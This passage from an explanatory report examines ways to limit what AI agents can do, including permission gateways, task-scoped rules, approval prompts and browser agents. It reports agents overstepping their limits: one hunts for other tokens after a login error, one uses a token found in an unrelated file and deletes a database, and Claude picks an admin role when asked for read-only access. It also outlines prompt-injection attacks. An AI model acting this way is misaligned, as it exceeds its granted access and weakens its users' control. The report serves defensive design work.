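|---|---|
| Refund $35 on order 1042 | The gateway forwards the command |
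| Refund another $35 on order 1042 | The gateway refuses, because the total would be $70 |
| Change the retailer's bank details | The gateway refuses, because no rule allows it |
| Refund $35 on each of 200 orders | The gateway forwards all 200 commands, worth $7,000 |
| Send a $5,000 refund straight to the payment company with a copied token | The payment company accepts it, and the gateway never receives the command |

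The rule limits access by object and amount, which most scopes can't do, and it works even if a customer's message has fooled the agent. The retailer could add a daily limit to prevent the 200 refunds. But a refund within the limits can still be wrong. *Beyond OAuth* points out that a $500 spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user said $100. Someone who sends the retailer's agent a false complaint might still get $50.

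The copied token is a more serious problem. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that began searching settings files for other tokens after a login error. The retailer therefore has to keep the broad token off every machine the agent can read. It should also run the agent in a sandbox that blocks direct connections to the payment company.

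A gateway may also fail because the vendor's API doesn't separate the actions. If the API changes an order by replacing its whole record, one command could issue a refund, change the delivery address and apply a discount. The gateway would have to compare the old and new records field by field, and the retailer would have to update that comparison whenever the vendor added a field. Other commands, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, contain too little information, so a gateway would have to look up what they affect. A gateway can't reliably check requests to a tool that accepts plain English, as one of Railway's does.

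Customers can use a gateway only with programs they can redirect to it. They probably couldn't put one between Salesforce and a product such as Drift, because Drift's maker runs it and connects it directly to Salesforce.

In the invented example from the start, finer tokens would save the average customer $500 in losses over five years. At RTI's hourly rate for finance staff, that pays for about nine hours of work, so an equally effective gateway would be worth building for that customer only if it took less staff time than that over the five years. A coding agent could write the rule above in minutes, but somebody has to host the gateway, protect its token and keep up with changes to the API. A bank could easily justify this work. But if 1,000 of the vendor's 10,000 customers spent $3,000 each, they would spend $3m in total, as much as finer tokens for everyone would have cost the vendor.

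### Rules for a single task

The refund rule suits an agent that does the same job every day. A general assistant's job changes with each request, so several research systems derive the rules from the request.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules about which tools an agent may call and with what values. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs that Alice listed in an email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. A separate logic program checks whether the proposal widens the agent's access. The system automatically applies changes that narrow access, but changes that widen it need approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the attempt fails because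 no rule allows the agent to send email.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions a task needs, using 600 requests written for an invented company. *Beyond OAuth* goes furthest with PAuth, a system in which each vendor's server reads the user's request and works out which command the agent should send. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Citi a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. Citi's server signs a statement that the balance is $400, so Chase's server accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and refuses one of $101.

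| System and test | Security result | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Success rate roughly unchanged |
| Shi and colleagues, a second benchmark (ASB) | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Success rate roughly unchanged |
| *Beyond OAuth*, extended AgentDojo | The system blocked all 634 bad commands | All 100 tasks went ahead |
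| Noyan, 100 test requests | The system removed 84.4% of access, weighted by risk | 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed |

Shi and colleagues got these results even though their system automatically approved every change that widened access. When people reviewed the rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so careful review wouldn't take much work.

In Noyan's study, matching permissions to the task removed 84.4% of the weighted access, compared with 27.9% for limits based on each department's role. But the 84.4% includes permissions removed by mistake. Noyan had decided in advance that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a necessary permission, and no version met that standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, reduced the share to 11%, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. The requests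 were invented, and a real company's would probably be messier.

Rules also enforce only what somebody thought to write down. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy into automatic checks. With Google's Gemma model, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo's banking tests from 46.5% to zero. But an agent using Meta's Llama still emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, because the written policy didn't forbid it. Some attacks also diverted payments to people the user had paid before, but the benchmark didn't count these attacks as successes.

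A task may not have a single narrowest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office products. Either of two permissions is enough for the task, but each allows things the other doesn't, and Microsoft gives both the same privilege rating. A tool that picks permissions for an agent needs some other way to decide which is safer.

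The need for such rules depends partly on the model. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four language models against planted instructions. On average, attacks succeeded 91% of the time when agents decided each step as they went, and 79% when they planned first. Newer models can do much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 test the company commissioned, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with permission checks turned off, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that resists attacks can still make mistakes, and PocketOS's agent made its mistake without being attacked.

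Developers can also train agents to take less access, which makes excessive requests less common but can't block them. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), training raised the share of tasks that an agent completed safely by 34 percentage points. The agent's ordinary success rate also rose, so it had not simply become more reluctant to act. With unfamiliar tools, however, it still needed explicit instructions to limit its access.

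### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product. Even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

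Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans from August 2026. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions. This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

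Many users had already found ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed any command, like the asterisks in AWS policies. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Approval therefore works poorly as the main limit on an agent that makes dozens of requests an hour. It should work better for rare and specific requests, such as the 6% of rule changes in Shi and colleagues' system.

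### Agents that use the website

Some agents operate the user's web browser instead of calling an API, clicking and typing as a person would, so API scopes don't apply to them. The website receives their commands as if from the logged-in user, so they can do almost anything that user can.

Perplexity's Comet browser works this way. When a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next steps. Perplexity says that the user's login details stay on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). If so, Comet avoids the password sharing that the old screen scraping of bank websites required, but its access is just as broad.

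Outside controls are also weaker for agents that click on a screen. Shi and colleagues' system doesn't cover them, because it checks the names of tools and the values they receive. A click might open an order or cancel it, depending on what the page shows at that moment. The browser's maker can add its own limits, but users have to trust that they work. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Perplexity faced a class action over whether its Comet browser's setting for access to browsing history was effective.

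A website that wants to limit agents first has to recognise them. Browsers normally send a label naming the software in use. In October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop presenting its Comet browser as Google Chrome and identify its agents. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could let them search but not buy, or block them entirely. It had already told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. A company that expects its agents to be blocked has good reason not to identify them.

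Early in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, on 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the judge also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had obtained. The appeals court suspended the judge's order while it considered the case, and cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that it was the user, with the assistant's help, who gained access to Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law or California's equivalent.

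The ruling covered only the meaning of "access" on the evidence so far. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and it left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court let the ruling stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

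Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

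The dispute is mainly about whether agents may enter Amazon's store, not what they may do there. If Amazon wins on its contract claims, other websites could decide which assistants their customers may use. If it loses, agents will keep the customer's full access. Customers would be better off with a separate login for agents that allowed, say, searches and purchases of up to $50. Only Amazon could enforce such a limit reliably, but it has little reason to offer one, because an agent with its own login would still bypass the advertising on Amazon's pages. British banks similarly had little reason to replace screen scraping until a regulator required them to.

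### Do outside controls reduce pressure on vendors?

Outside controls probably reduce the pressure on vendors most among large customers. A bank with its own engineers can build gateways for the products it uses, and it also has the best chance of persuading a vendor to offer finer tokens. Once it has paid for a gateway, those tokens are worth less to it, so *N* in the vendor's test falls. Small firms still have broad tokens, and they lose a large customer's help in pressing the vendor for finer ones.

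Gateways can reveal demand that vendors would otherwise miss. A customer that pays engineers to limit refunds would probably also pay something for a token that did the same, and that spending is stronger evidence of demand than a few posts on a support forum. But not all spending on gateways reflects demand for the vendor's own permissions. A gateway can also apply one set of rules to ten products, or stop an agent from reading private data in one and sending it out through another. Customers would still want those functions if every vendor offered tokens with fine-grained permissions.

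Users' habits suggest that demand is weaker than this spending implies. Claude Code's users often chose broad rules when narrow ones were available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) had more permissions than they needed. A vendor could conclude from this evidence that few customers would use finer tokens, but people who choose broad rules to avoid interruptions might accept narrow ones if their agent chose the settings.

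For small firms, the strongest substitute for fine-grained vendor permissions is the controls built into agents, because they need little or no set-up. However, each maker's controls limit only its own agent, so a thief or another company's agent could still use the token's full permissions. The controls can also block a role that is too broad, but the agent can switch to a narrower one only if the vendor has created it. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and its auto mode blocked the action.

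Outside controls could also make finer permissions easier for vendors to provide. If the retailer's payment company offered a token that could only issue refunds, the gateway could enforce the $50 limit, and the company wouldn't have to build dollar limits into its tokens. A thief who copied the token could not change the retailer's bank details. The company would still have to separate refunds from its other commands, but each customer could set its own limits on amounts and orders. PAuth would require much more work from vendors, because every vendor's server would have to interpret the user's request and check signed information from the others.
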